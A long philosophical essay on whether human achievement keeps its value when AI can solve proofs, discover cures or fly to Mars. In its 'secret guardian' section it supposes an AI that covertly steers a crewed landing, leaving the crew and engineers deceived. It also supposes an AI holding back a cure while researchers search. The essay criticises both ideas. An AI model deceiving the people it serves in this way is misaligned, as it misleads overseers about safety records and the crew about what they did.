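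In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026), Tao compares AI that solves problems to machines that lift the weights at a gym. A student who only reads perfect explanations will not improve. But people lift weights at a gym for the exercise, and they kept doing so after forklifts were invented. Students could likewise train on solved problems, as most already do for years, and an AI that explained perfectly could also choose suitable exercises and withhold the answers.

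The AI couldn't give students a career to train for. Tristan Humbert, who was applying for postdoctoral jobs in October, spent the morning after the release rewriting a research plan that had become obsolete. Universities could pay people for understanding and teaching instead of new theorems, and Tao argues for a shift of that kind. If they don't, students will lose their prospects however well the AI explains its work.

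One kind of credit is owed to people whose ideas an AI used. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying the unusual approach he and Alpöge had spent months developing, and that OpenAI denied having had any access to their work. A complete and honest account of where each idea came from would settle such disputes and restore this kind of credit.

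The other part is the credit for solving the problem, which no explanation can restore. Institutions could still award it to a human. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge should get the prize for the Riemann hypothesis, and its president, Martin Bridson, says in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". Alpöge has some claim to authorship because he chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he understood. After that, he says, Claude far outpaced him. On Bradford's account of competence, he is well above Charlie the golfer but lacks justified beliefs about a large part of how the proof works. A prize for the whole proof would give him more credit than he claims.

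Many people would presumably not want credit on those terms, just as Nozick's deceived artist wouldn't want praise the art didn't deserve. If mathematicians want credit mainly as recognition of something they did, then losing the activity also means losing the credit.

### The years of quiet thinking

Duminil-Copin compares the AI proofs to being airdropped on the summit of Mount Everest, which he says is very different from climbing it. A perfect explanation would let mathematicians understand why each step of a proof is there and enjoy the result, but they still wouldn't have found the proof themselves. For now the Riemann proof offers less than that, because nobody fully understands it, and it mainly gives mathematicians reliable evidence that the result is true.

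The comparison is a little unfair to mathematics, because standing on Everest has almost no value apart from the climb, while a proof is useful to people who had no part in finding it. But it does isolate what is lost even when an AI explains its proof perfectly. If *c* is the value of people having done the work themselves, then every earlier human proof was worth *a* + *b* + *c*, and a perfectly explained AI proof is worth *a* + *b*. The testimonies from October provide some evidence about whether *c* is more than zero.

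The clearest account of the loss comes from Tasmin Chu, an early-career mathematician who studies percolation, or how connections form in random networks. Daily Maverick reports that she grieved for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on a problem, not for the answer. Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on a conjecture in algebra with a group that was making about one breakthrough a year. He compared this to slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton, until a company dynamited the site, handed over the bones (the result) and drove off. Mint's *Zero-sum game?* reports that a doctoral student, in a post that went viral, described a "spiritual crisis" at the thought of mathematicians becoming spectators. Even Levent Alpöge, who had the best reason to celebrate, wrote of losing "a principal guiding light" in the announcement that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the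 Riemann Hypothesis*, though he also called it the dawn of something far greater.

These people had other reasons to be upset. Chu had to rewrite a grant proposal due the following week. Nearly everyone resented OpenAI for releasing the papers without warning or consultation, and might have minded less if a colleague had solved the same problems one at a time. The testimonies were also voluntary, and people who felt fine had less reason to write one. *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (Crooked Timber blog, 2026) adds that mathematicians are unusual in agreeing on a list of important open questions. Philosophy has no such list, so an AI could hardly wipe out a philosopher's plans overnight. Researchers in other fields may also be less vulnerable to this kind of loss.

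Most people who defend struggle also defend it as a means to something else. Tao's gym is for building strength. Gowers's failed proof taught him about sequences. The writer Alberto, in *Millennium Pastimes* (2026), says that we shouldn't love struggle for its own sake, and that difficulty has value because it makes us realise more of our potential. An AI that respected only these reasons could replace research with good exercises. Chu's grief is different, because she didn't mention any purpose for the years of thinking.

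She can still enjoy the problems now, so it isn't enough for a hedonist to answer that she was looking forward to enjoying them. Jagran Josh's *‘Annihilated My Research Area’* quotes a reply on X saying that finding the solution can't annihilate a field of research. She could leave OpenAI's paper unread and think about percolation for as long as she liked. If that seems a poor substitute, it must be because somebody already has the answer, since the thinking itself would be the same. Tao said that one cannot unhear a spoiler, but the problem would be spoiled even for a mathematician who had heard only that a proof exists.

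If OpenAI had kept the proof secret, Chu would have had her quiet years and might have found her own proof, just as happy as if OpenAI had never had one. If she later found out and minded, then she wanted more than the experience of research. The secret proof would only have made her work unnecessary. She would have worked just as hard and as competently, and she could still have failed.

A real mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, is in a similar position. He had been writing his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and had shown drafts to colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. The proof runs to more than 900 pages, and he says it is far from ready. If he completes it, he will have proved the hypothesis by his own competent effort, which is an achievement by any of the philosophers' definitions. People may well understand his proof before they understand Claude's.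 But the world learned on 20 November, without his help, that the hypothesis is true.

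## A disease cured by AI rather than by people

Nobody will die if Masullo takes another ten years to finish his proof. Delays do more harm in medicine, where most of the people who need a discovery are not the ones hoping to make it. A patient with failing lungs wants a drug that works, and she may not care whether a chemist or a computer thought of it.

Some patients already take drugs that AI helped to find. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine announced the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Regulators usually want to see a large Phase 3 trial before they approve a drug, and Insilico calls this the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

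People still did much of the work. Insilico's software suggested a protein for the drug to target and designed molecules that might act on it. People wrote the software and chose which suggestions to follow up. Chemists made the molecules, other scientists tested them in the laboratory, and doctors gave the drug to volunteers. Much of the remaining time will be spent finding out how patients respond, and better software for designing molecules would hardly shorten that work.

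In the delivered cure, by contrast, an AI does nearly all the work of discovery and gives the medical researcher a treatment she had hoped to find herself. The patients benefit, but to judge what she loses, we need to know why achievement is valuable.

### Why achievement might be valuable

Bradford thinks an achievement's value depends partly on its difficulty, so people could lose something when an AI cures a disease, even though the treatment is the same whoever finds it. Her comparison of climbing Everest with riding up in a helicopter counts against valuing an achievement only by what it produces, because both end at the same summit. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji, 2018) sets out her argument about two novelists who write equally good books. Smith has the usual frustrations, while Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog during the writing and finds the whole process agonising.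 Bradford thinks Jones achieves more, and since the books are equally good, only the difficulty can explain why. Overcoming difficulty exercises the will, and doing it competently exercises reason. She holds that exercising these human capacities is good in itself.

If so, the researcher loses a chance to exercise her will and reason, but she could exercise them on something else. Bradford allows that a valuable product can add to an achievement's value, but only as an extra. Hirji points out that, in core value, a third grader's simple equation could equal a mathematician's new proof if both tried equally hard.

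In one of Hirji's counterexamples, a talented scientist fails to find the cure for a rare disease because a jealous colleague contaminates her samples. She may have tried as hard as if she had succeeded, yet the colleague seems to have robbed her of something as well as harming the patients. Hirji concludes that people can fully express some abilities only by producing a certain result. An AI that found the cure first would also keep the scientist from that result, though unlike the colleague it would help the patients.

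The philosopher Thomas Hurka gives success a larger role. Dietz (2023) reports in *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?* that Hurka regards achievement as largely a mirror image of knowledge. When you know something, your belief matches the world, and when you achieve something, you make the world match your intention, in neither case by luck. If knowledge is worth having for its own sake, achievement presumably is too. Hurka also thinks that a more valuable product makes the achievement itself more valuable, so curing malaria would be a more valuable achievement than climbing Everest if the two were otherwise equal.

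But the parallel between knowledge and achievement is imperfect. If the AI explains to the researcher how the treatment works, she can come to know it as well as if she had found it out herself, but the explanation can't make the cure her achievement. Whatever makes achievement valuable must therefore include something that knowledge doesn't need, and her own effort is an obvious candidate.

Simon Keller thinks that achieving any goal makes a person better off in one respect, and that the benefit grows with the productive effort she put in. This would explain why you seem to gain nothing when Parfit's stranger recovers. You wanted the recovery but did nothing to bring it about. Likewise, the researcher might be delighted by an AI's cure but no better off in Keller's sense.

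Keller holds that a goal's worth makes no difference to how much achieving it benefits a person, and that even achieving an immoral goal counts. An example from Dietz makes this hard to accept. A scientist could cure a rare disease, or she could devote her research to questions of no scientific interest. Even if she worked equally hard and succeeded either way, the life with the cure seems better for her, not just for the patients.

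### What counts as difficult when an AI is available

Most of these theories need some account of difficulty, and a powerful AI makes that harder to give. Von Kriegstein counts a task as difficult if an average adult would probably fail at it. But he notes that a rich kid who buys an expensive car does something the average person can't, without doing anything difficult. He therefore suggests separating internal endowments, such as talent, from external ones, such as wealth. Talent enables a person to do more difficult things, while wealth makes the same things less difficult, and a disease-curing AI looks more like wealth.

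Von Kriegstein's distinction isn't always easy to apply. Hirji adapts a story by Virginia Woolf about William and Judith, equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William goes to school, is then free to write in London, and produces masterpieces. Judith's family keeps her busy with chores and marries her off, and she writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. William's success depends on both his talent and his circumstances, so it is hard to say how much of it counts as his own under the distinction. The same question arises for a scientist who is unusually good at directing AI because she trained at a university that could afford it.

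Hirji replaces the requirement of difficulty with a requirement that the activity test the limit of one of the person's capacities, such as reason or creativity. Sometimes this takes great effort, but a violinist can also test her limits in a performance so polished that it feels effortless. The worth of the product matters indirectly, because a gifted poet can't fully express her gift without writing good poems. The weakness of this view is that people have different limits, so a student who tests hers by repeating a known experiment would seem to achieve as much as a scientist who discovers a cure.

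Dunkle (2019) argues in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* that the value of an achievement depends on how much effort the average competitor would need. He wants to avoid rewarding pointless suffering. If a writer injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, under his skin before starting an essay, the work becomes harder but the essay is no greater an achievement. A researcher who ignored an AI that all her colleagues were using would be a bit like this writer. If all the researchers agreed to do without the AI, the discovery could count as difficult again, much as the rules of baseball make it difficult to hit a double, but their patients haven't agreed to those rules.

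Dunkle's account also has an odd consequence. Because he looks at what competitors would have to do, he accepts that a treasure hunter who finds a well-hidden treasure with a dowsing rod has a valuable achievement. It seems to follow that somebody who found a cure by reading horoscopes would have one too, and Hirji and Bradford both deny this. Dunkle also thinks the value doesn't depend on what happens to the product, so an artist's life goes better for having made a beautiful painting even if it burns in a studio fire immediately afterwards.

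### A scientist who directs an AI

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call what people may lose at work an "achievement gap". Writers on AI ethics already worried about responsibility gaps, in which a machine does harm and nobody deserves the blame. In an achievement gap, a machine does something good and no person deserves much praise. Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by the value of the result, the person's part in causing it beyond mere luck, the effort and time she put in, and whether she acted voluntarily. When an AI delivers a cure, the result is enormously valuable, but the researcher contributed little to it and put in little effort or time.

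People can keep their jobs and still lose achievements. A scientist might plan the research and leave the execution to machines, or she might only keep the machines running. An AI might even do the planning and tell a technician what to put in which test tube. The technician could be essential to the cure and still deserve very little credit for it. This doesn't prove that people will achieve less overall, because AI might also let small teams take on diseases that nobody could have tackled before.

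How much a scientist achieves by directing an AI depends on what she understands. Suppose she chooses a weak point in the malaria parasite, sees why the AI's early candidates would poison the liver, and changes the plan. Bradford would probably count her as competent, because she understands enough of how her actions lead to the treatment. She might not follow every calculation, but the head of a large laboratory doesn't follow every experiment either.

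Now suppose she types a request for a malaria treatment and waits. She correctly and justifiably believes that this AI usually finds what people ask for, but she knows almost nothing else about how her request leads to the drug. On Bradford's account, that is probably too little for her to count as competent. On a rival account, a person only has to take steps that make the outcome more likely, and take them for that reason. She meets that standard, since asking a capable AI is a sensible way to get a treatment. Getting the drug this way still wouldn't be much of an achievement, because it was easy.

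A result can sometimes be a group's achievement without being any one member's. The people at Insilico can together understand enough about the software, the chemistry and the trials, even if none of them fully understands all three. If rentosertib works, it will probably be the group's achievement. But as AI takes over more of the steps, even the group's combined knowledge covers less of what happened.

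Kieval argues in *Artificial achievements* that AI systems can have achievements of their own. He thinks AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol has the essential features of an achievement as Bradford describes them, and that the credit belongs directly to the system. Bradford traces the value of achievement to distinctively human capacities, so if Kieval is right, some achievements may have no value.

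Someone could object that Bradford, as Dunkle reads her, treats effort as something a person feels, so an AI that felt nothing as it searched would face no difficulty in that sense. But even if Kieval is right, the researcher is no better off. She wanted to make the discovery herself, and the AI's achievement can't replace hers any more than a rival laboratory's could.

### Work that makes no difference

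Dietz thinks people want to make contributions, not just achieve things. He defines a contribution as an achievement that leaves the world better than it would otherwise have been. If you help your nephew with homework he would have finished just as quickly alone, you help produce a good result but don't really contribute.

He illustrates the threat from AI with a new version of the Sisyphus myth. The gods decide that the next time Sisyphus gets his boulder to the top of the hill, it will stay there and become part of a marvellous temple. They also send Heracles, who could easily push the boulder up, to help. Sisyphus can insist on doing it himself, but his labour no longer makes any difference, because the boulder would have reached the top without him.

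A researcher could likewise insist on doing the work herself. The table compares a researcher who directs an AI that does most of the work with one who ignores the AI and finds the same treatment herself three years later. None of these philosophers discusses either case, so the verdicts are inferences from their theories.

| Theory | Value of directing the AI | Value of finding it alone, three years later |
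|---|---|---|
| Bradford | Small, because she tries less hard and understands less | Large |
| Keller | Small, because little of the effort is hers | Large |
| von Kriegstein | Small, because the AI makes success likely | Large |
| Hirji | Depends on whether directing the AI tests her limits | Large, if the work tests her limits |
| Dunkle | Small, if other researchers could do the same as easily | Small, once most researchers use the AI |
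| Dietz, on contributions | Depends on whether somebody else would have asked the AI | None, and patients are worse off for the wait |

Most of the theories favour the researcher who works alone, but they explain what is good about achieving something, so none of them implies that she ought to make patients wait for a cure so that she can find it alone.

### What a delay costs

Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, according to *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025), the World Health Organization's summary of its annual report. That is about 1,670 a day. About 95% of the deaths were in the organization's African Region, and most were of children under five.

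A new drug wouldn't save everyone who dies of malaria. CIDRAP's *WHO celebrates progress against malaria, but warns that hurdles remain* quotes Daniel Ngamije, the WHO's malaria director, calling it "a preventable and curable disease". People die of it partly because nets, vaccines and medicines don't reach them. Resistance to the main drugs is also spreading, so a better treatment would still help a great deal.

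Suppose *d* people die of malaria each day, a new treatment would eventually prevent a share *f* of these deaths, and its discovery comes *T* days late. The delay then causes about *d* × *f* × *T* additional deaths. This holds even if the treatment takes ten years to distribute, because every stage of the distribution happens *T* days later. The number would be lower if malaria was already declining for other reasons. It would be zero if something else was holding the treatment up, such as a factory that wouldn't be ready for another year.

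If the treatment would prevent half of malaria deaths, about 840 more people would die for each day it was delayed, and 305,000 for each year. If the researcher with the steered cure had spent her three years on malaria, about 915,000 people would have died so that she could find a treatment the AI already had.

If a one-year delay lets 1,000 researchers make the discovery themselves, each one's share of the authorship would have to be worth more than 305 lives to justify it. Even if the achievements of a hundred researchers together were worth as much as one child's life, which seems generous, more than 30 million researchers would have to benefit to make up for the lives lost in a year's delay.

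The calculation changes if everyone cares about human authorship. People took pride in the Moon landing without having worked on it, and they might want humans to be the ones who beat malaria. Among eight billion people, 305,000 deaths is about one death per 26,000 people. By this calculation, the delay would be worthwhile if each person valued human authorship enough to accept a 1 in 26,000 risk of death for it. Valuing it that much wouldn't be absurd, since plenty of people accept risks of that size for a hobby.

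### Whose consent?

Climbers choose their own risk, but the risk from delaying the cure would fall almost entirely on children in Africa, while people all over the world would share the pride. Adding up everyone's values hides this, so an AI that compared only the totals could let those children die to give many people elsewhere a small satisfaction.

A researcher can agree to wait for her own treatment, but not on anyone else's behalf. The delay would need the consent of those who would fall ill or die during it, and nobody knows in advance who they are. Most are too young to consent, and some haven't been born. Their parents could decide for them, but we expect parents to make medical decisions for the child's benefit, not so that a scientist can make a discovery. It is hard to imagine a fair process in which all of these people would agree.

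It is easier to imagine patients agreeing to wait when the condition is mild. Adults with hay fever might be happy to put up with it for a few more summers so that a team they admired could finish its work. Each of them would still have to be free to refuse, and withholding the treatment from anyone who did would be hard to defend.

Many malaria researchers live among the people they are trying to help, so the two groups overlap. Some have also given up a great deal for their work. Douglas Portmore argues that achieving a goal can redeem what a person sacrificed for it, such as leisure or time with her family. If an AI cures malaria first, a scientist who missed her children's childhoods for her research may feel that she did so for nothing. That is a serious loss, and other people could owe her recognition or support for it, but patients don't owe it to her to wait longer for a cure.

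A researcher who hopes to cure malaria probably wouldn't ask an AI to leave it uncured so that she could cure it herself. People who want to cure a disease usually want to do so only if it still needs curing. Similarly, a firefighter may hope to be on duty if a house catches fire, but she doesn't hope for a fire, and we think something has gone badly wrong with a firefighter who starts one. The researcher's wish therefore gives an AI no reason to leave malaria uncured. An AI that satisfied her informed preference would probably hand over the treatment, even though she would be sad to have missed the discovery.

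The AI might try to please everyone by keeping the treatment in reserve while the researchers look for it. If it would release the treatment after they failed, the researchers are in Sisyphus's position, and their work affects the patients only by making them wait. If it wouldn't, their work does matter, but only because the AI is prepared to let patients die when the researchers fail.

Dietz considers the similar idea that Sisyphus could send Heracles away, and compares it to banning technologies that threaten our jobs. He thinks this would be futile, even though the temple would still get built, because we should look at the difference people make through everything they do. Sisyphus would create the need for his labour by dismissing Heracles and then meet that need, so the two actions together would gain nothing. Doing the same with malaria would be worse than futile, because people would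 die in the meantime.

### Keeping the struggle for unimportant goals

We could avoid the conflict by giving AI the goals that other people urgently need met and keeping those where being slow does no harm. Bradford's theory supports this, because people can exercise will and reason in climbing a mountain as well as in working on malaria. Dunkle recounts that Bradford imagines a utopia where everything people need is available at the touch of a button, and expects that they would still find ways to challenge themselves. Keller's theory supports it too, since he counts any goal. On either view, the researcher could in principle make up her whole loss elsewhere.

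Many people would feel that something was still missing. In a dialogue by the philosopher Bernard Suits, which Dietz quotes, a character objects that people like to do scientific research "to some purpose". Dietz also imagines an entrepreneur whose yogurt is a huge success. She realises one night that if she had never gone into business, people would just be eating another yogurt and be no worse off. She has met a real challenge, but Dietz thinks her doubts are sensible. A researcher who took up mountaineering after the AI cured malaria might have the same doubts about climbing.

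But a goal can be worthwhile without anybody needing it. Nobody's life depended on Judith's sonnets, but writing great ones would still have been a greater achievement. The division of labour therefore needn't leave people with only trivial things to do. They could write poems, or try to understand how a parasite evolved, even if it no longer kills anyone.

Such goals also survive competition from AI better than urgent ones do. If an AI writes a wonderful poem, Judith's poem is no worse. But once an AI has protected a child from malaria, nobody else can do it. People would lose the chance to be needed in that way, and some, including many doctors and nurses, build their lives around being needed. An AI could preserve that chance only by leaving somebody in need. Dietz imagines Sisyphus as a gardener in a garden so perfect that he can't find any weeds. He could sow some to dig up later, but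 the garden would be no better for his work.

For now, people can still do plenty of work against malaria that makes a difference. In 2024 the world spent $3.9 billion fighting it, less than half of WHO's 2025 target of $9.3 billion. If an AI developed a better vaccine tomorrow, somebody would still have to pay for it and deliver it to villages. A health worker who took it to a village where nobody else would have gone would be making a contribution in Dietz's sense, even though she had no part in discovering it.

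## A journey to Mars that could fail

Hardly anyone needs a Mars landing the way a child with malaria needs treatment. If an AI could put people on Mars tomorrow but waited twenty years so that humans could try it themselves, the delay would probably kill nobody. A few people think the landing is urgent. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is building a rocket for the trip, wants humans to live on more than one planet, and for that purpose it hardly matters who designs or flies the ship. For many others, much of the value may lie in making the journey, and perhaps in the possibility of failure.

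### Plans and machines in late 2026

Nobody has a firm date for a crewed flight to Mars. In July, Musk said people would land there in about five to seven years. IT之家's *马斯克再次更新人类登陆火星时间表，称“大约5至7年后”能实现* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that he had already made at least ten such predictions and in 2020 was very confident of a landing in 2026. Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, said SpaceX's first priority is the Moon. He thinks nuclear propulsion may be the most realistic way to get four astronauts to Mars within 10 to 15 years.

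SpaceX's Starship rocket reached orbit for the first time on 28 September, with nobody aboard. According to WAM's *SpaceX’s latest Starship engine failure could affect Nasa’s Moon mission programme* (2026), one of the ship's three main engines shut down unexpectedly and the flight ended several hours early. As Thomas explains in *Elon Musk Says Starship Needs Just 6–8 Refueling Launches to Reach Moon*, SpaceX has not yet refuelled one Starship from another in orbit. It plans to try in early 2027. Starship needs refuelling even to reach the Moon, where NASA aims to land astronauts in 2028.

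Machines are already exploring Mars. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) reports that NASA's Perseverance rover reached a total of 45.22 kilometres on 11 October, a record for any world other than Earth. The rover has driven more than 90% of that distance autonomously and collected 29 samples, according to *NASA Mars Rover Sets Record That Was 15 Years In The Making* (Leong, 2026). One rock has features that might be traces of ancient microbes.

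In December 2025, Claude planned two of the rover's drives, of 210 and 246 metres. Human planners normally study the terrain and mark points for the rover to follow. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that this time the model studied images from orbit and chose the points, and engineers tested the resulting commands on a virtual copy of the rover. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers made only minor changes, such as adjusting the route between some sand ripples that were clearer in photographs from the ground. The engineers expect this method to halve planning time.

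Human geologists on Mars could probably still do a lot that rovers can't. But as rovers improve, the knowledge we could gain becomes a weaker reason to send a crew.

### A ride to Mars

The engineer who hopes to walk on Mars could get there with far more help than the rover's drivers had. Suppose an AI designs and builds the ship, flies it, and lands it on Mars with her aboard. She would be on the real planet, which CelestAI's simulation couldn't offer, and anyone who cared only about people being on Mars would be satisfied. But she would have arrived without doing the work of getting there, like Duminil-Copin's mathematicians, who reach the summit of Everest without climbing it.

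Astronauts have always been passengers to some extent. Neil Armstrong didn't build the rocket that took him to the Moon, but the people who did could together explain how it worked and why it arrived, so the landing was their achievement as a group. If an AI did all the designing and flying, no group of people could claim the landing in that way. The rover drives didn't go nearly that far, because the engineers understood the route Claude planned and could have planned it themselves.

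The best-known argument for making such a journey because it is difficult comes from President John F. Kennedy. In a speech at Rice University, *Not because they are easy, but because they are hard* (Kennedy, 1962), he defended his plan to send people to the Moon within the decade. Difficulty can't be a sufficient reason, since counting the grains of sand in Texas would also be difficult. But Kennedy also said that the goal would "organize and measure the best of our energies and skills". If an AI has secretly guaranteed the result, the goal can still organise people's efforts, but it can't measure their skill, because the ship will land however well or badly they work.

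Kennedy gave other reasons too, including new knowledge, jobs in Houston, and the need for America to lead in space so that space would not become a theatre of war. An AI's rocket could have served most of these purposes. He was also defending a space budget that had tripled since January 1961, which gave him a motive to make a hard and expensive project sound noble. So the speech shows that difficulty can appeal to people as a reason to go, but not how much it would matter to them if there were an easy way.

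### William James and the real fight

The American philosopher and psychologist William James made a fuller case for real stakes. In "What Makes a Life Significant", a lecture in *Talks To Teachers On Psychology* (James, 1899), he describes a summer visit to Chautauqua, a lakeside educational resort in New York State. It had a college, a chorus of seven hundred, every kind of sport and daily lectures, and no poverty, crime or police. James went for a day and stayed for a week because it charmed him, yet he was astonished to feel relieved when he left. He decided that the place lacked "precipitousness", by which he meant strength, intensity and danger. He thought people want to see a struggle going on, and at Chautauqua it was already over.

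An AI that tracked James's contentment during that week would have given Chautauqua a high score and kept him there.

James didn't fully trust his relief. On the train towards Buffalo he saw a workman on the edge of a very tall iron structure, and realised that he had been a distant spectator of life, wanting heroism to watch and missing it in ordinary work. For a while he admired manual labour above all else, but he came to think this was a mistake too. He quotes Walter Wyckoff, who had worked as an unskilled labourer among men who had to sell their strength or go hungry. James concluded that the significance of a life depends both on inner virtues such as courage and on a person's outer situation, including how far-reaching their task is.

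The Chautauqua example therefore gives weak support for leaving danger in a Mars mission. The public might find a dangerous flight more inspiring, but the crew would bear the danger. And if struggle isn't enough to make a life significant, an AI couldn't improve a pointless mission by making it harder.

James comes closer to the question in *Is Life Worth Living?*, an address defending religious faith. He thinks life is no better than "a game of private theatricals" unless it is a real fight, in which success gains something for the universe. His evidence that the fight is real is that it feels real. That evidence won't help us judge a particular mission, because a secretly protected crew would feel the same.

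His account of how people win such fights is more useful. He writes that nobody gains a victory "except upon a maybe". He imagines a climber who can escape danger only by a terrible leap. If the climber trusts himself, he makes it, but if he doubts, he hesitates until he is trembling and then falls. Either result was possible until he acted, and his attitude helped decide which happened. On this reading, a fight is real when success gains something and the outcome depends partly on what the person does.

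### Danger, doubt and the chance of failure

"Risk" can mean several things, and an AI could remove one without removing the others. The mission is at risk if the crew might not reach Mars, and lives are at risk if somebody might die. NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out, which endangered nobody. The crew of Apollo 13 never landed on the Moon, but they got home alive.

The objective chance of failure is different from the uncertainty the crew feels. It depends on the ship, the crew and everything else that could affect the result, whatever anyone believes about it. The crew might be terrified in a ship that couldn't fail, or relaxed in one with a cracked fuel line that nobody had noticed.

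Achievement doesn't require risking your life. Masullo may have wasted years on his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but his life isn't at risk. Achievement doesn't require feeling uncertain either. A pilot who has trained so well that she never doubts her landing has achieved no less than a nervous one.

It is harder to say whether achievement needs an objective chance that the mission will fail. Bradford's definition doesn't require one, and von Kriegstein's measure of difficulty depends only on whether most people would fail. But we can't learn from a definition whether something important is missing when success is guaranteed. To find out, we need a case that removes the possibility of failure and changes as little else as possible.

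### The secret guardian

Suppose a crew has a 70% chance of landing on Mars by its own efforts, in a ship that people designed. An AI is secretly watching. If the crew were about to fail, the AI would correct the ship's course without their noticing, and they would believe they had made the landing themselves. On this flight the crew doesn't need help, so the AI never acts, but the ship would have landed whatever they did.

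The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used cases like this to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*). Philosophers mostly took this principle for granted until Frankfurt's *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* (1969) described situations in which someone can't act differently, but the conditions that rule out the alternative don't influence what the person does.

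*Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* (2009) sets out Frankfurt's example. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black would rather not reveal this, so he waits until Jones is about to decide, and he will step in only if Jones is clearly going to decide against it. In the important version, Jones decides on the action for his own reasons and Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet it seems wrong to excuse him, or to withhold praise if the action was good.

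By the same reasoning, the crew still deserve credit for the landing. The AI's readiness made the landing certain, but it was the crew who caused it, and they understood how their actions were doing so. In the steered cure, by contrast, the AI planted the clues that the researcher followed, so its help was among the causes of her success.

Some philosophers reply that Jones did have an alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains that Black needs some sign that Jones is about to decide the other way, perhaps a moment of hesitation. Jones could have given that sign, and philosophers call this small alternative a "flicker of freedom". It may be too small to matter, but the crew had a much larger alternative. Although the ship was certain to land, they could have botched the descent and needed a rescue, in which case they would not have landed it by themselves.

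The crew's achievement therefore seems undiminished. Landing the ship unaided was as hard as it would have been without the guardian, their chance of doing so was still 70%, and they did it competently.

Without the guardian, the crew's skill would have decided whether people reached Mars on that flight. Because the guardian ensured that people would get there anyway, it removed most of what Dietz calls the crew's contribution. Their skill still decided whether people or an AI made the landing. The crew therefore won something real, even by James's standard, if we care about human authorship, but their work made no difference if we care only about people being on Mars.

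### Judging the guardian before launch

The AI can't defend its plan by pointing only to the flights on which it does nothing, because it has to decide before launch, when it doesn't know whether the crew will need it. On average, three flights in ten will end with astronauts who really are on Mars but wrongly believe they landed without help.

If people later find out about the plan, it also harms the crews that succeed unaided. Anyone, including the crew, who knows that a guardian was watching but not whether it acted should be only 70% confident that the crew landed the ship themselves. The AI could tell the crew that it never intervened, but they might reasonably doubt an AI that had been willing to deceive them.

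Secret rescues would also mislead engineers. After ten flights, their record would show ten successful landings. Without help, a ship and crew with a 70% chance of success would produce that record only about 3% of the time (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028). The engineers would conclude that the ship was much safer than it is. They might then shorten the training or start sending families, relying on rescues they didn't know about.

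So far the AI has known exactly when it was needed, but a real one would often have to act on a warning, and crews sometimes recover from frightening situations. During the first Moon landing, the computer raised alarms, and Armstrong steered past a field of boulders with little fuel left. A cautious AI might well have taken over. Suppose that in 100 flights the AI rescues all 30 crews that would have failed, but also intervenes in 10 flights that the crews would have saved on their own. Only 60 crews then land unaided instead of 70, and the ten that lose their achievement would probably have had some of the most impressive landings. If the AI waits longer to avoid this, it will act too late to save some of the crews that need it.

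### An open guardian, and one that saves only lives

Many of these problems disappear if the guardian is open about its role. The crew knows before launch that the AI will land the ship if they can't, and the AI tells everyone afterwards whether it did. A crew that lands unaided then knows what it has achieved, and the engineers have an accurate record of the landing.

But knowing about the guardian may change how people behave. The crew might practise less or choose a more dangerous landing site, which would lower their chance of landing unaided. They might also fly better without the fear of dying.

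Some people would feel that an open guardian had taken something away, even if they flew just as they would have without it. Student pilots celebrate their first solo flight, although they may have flown just as well the day before with an instructor at a second set of controls. Perhaps they value having nobody there to save them. They may also be celebrating the instructor's trust, or proof that the instructor hadn't been quietly helping. An open guardian that honestly reports what it did could give the Mars crew that proof, but not the experience of being on their own.

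Another kind of guardian would save lives but let the mission fail. A launch escape system already does something like this when it pulls the crew's capsule away from a failing rocket and ends the flight. The Apollo rockets had one, and it would be odd to think less of the Moon landings for that reason.

To compare the guardians, suppose that 30 of every 100 flights would fail without help. The crew would die in 10 of those and get home safely in the other 20. In the table, a guardian always works, intervenes only when necessary, and tells the crew about itself unless it is secret.

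| Results of 100 flights | People reach Mars | Crew land unaided | Crew die | Crew wrongly think they landed unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 70 | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| Secret guardian | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Open guardian | 100 | About 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Open guardian that saves only lives | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The guardian that saves only lives lets 30 landings fail that the other guardians would make succeed. This would be unacceptable for a malaria treatment, because patients would die when the researchers failed. But nobody would die for lack of a Mars landing, and a crew that gets home can try again. In exchange, whether people reach Mars still depends on the crew and the engineers.

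Openly protecting the crew does remove an opportunity for courage. James quotes William Salter as saying that the essence of courage is to stake one's life on a possibility. If the protection were secret, the crew would be just as brave, because they would believe they could die, but they would also be needlessly afraid for months. If they knew about it, they would still risk years of work, but not their lives.

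Few people would let ten crews in a hundred die so that the other ninety could be braver. Kennedy called the voyage to the Moon the most hazardous and dangerous adventure in history, but in the same speech he counted bringing the ship safely home among the hard things Americans would have to do. An astronaut who understood all this and still refused protection for herself would have a better claim than a researcher who wanted patients to wait, because she would be risking her own life. But she couldn't refuse protection for the rest of the crew.

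### Would anyone make the flight more dangerous?

A sceptic can say that people value success despite risk and see no value in the risk itself. We admire a surgeon who saves a patient after an artery tears, but we would be appalled if she had cut the artery to make the operation more challenging.

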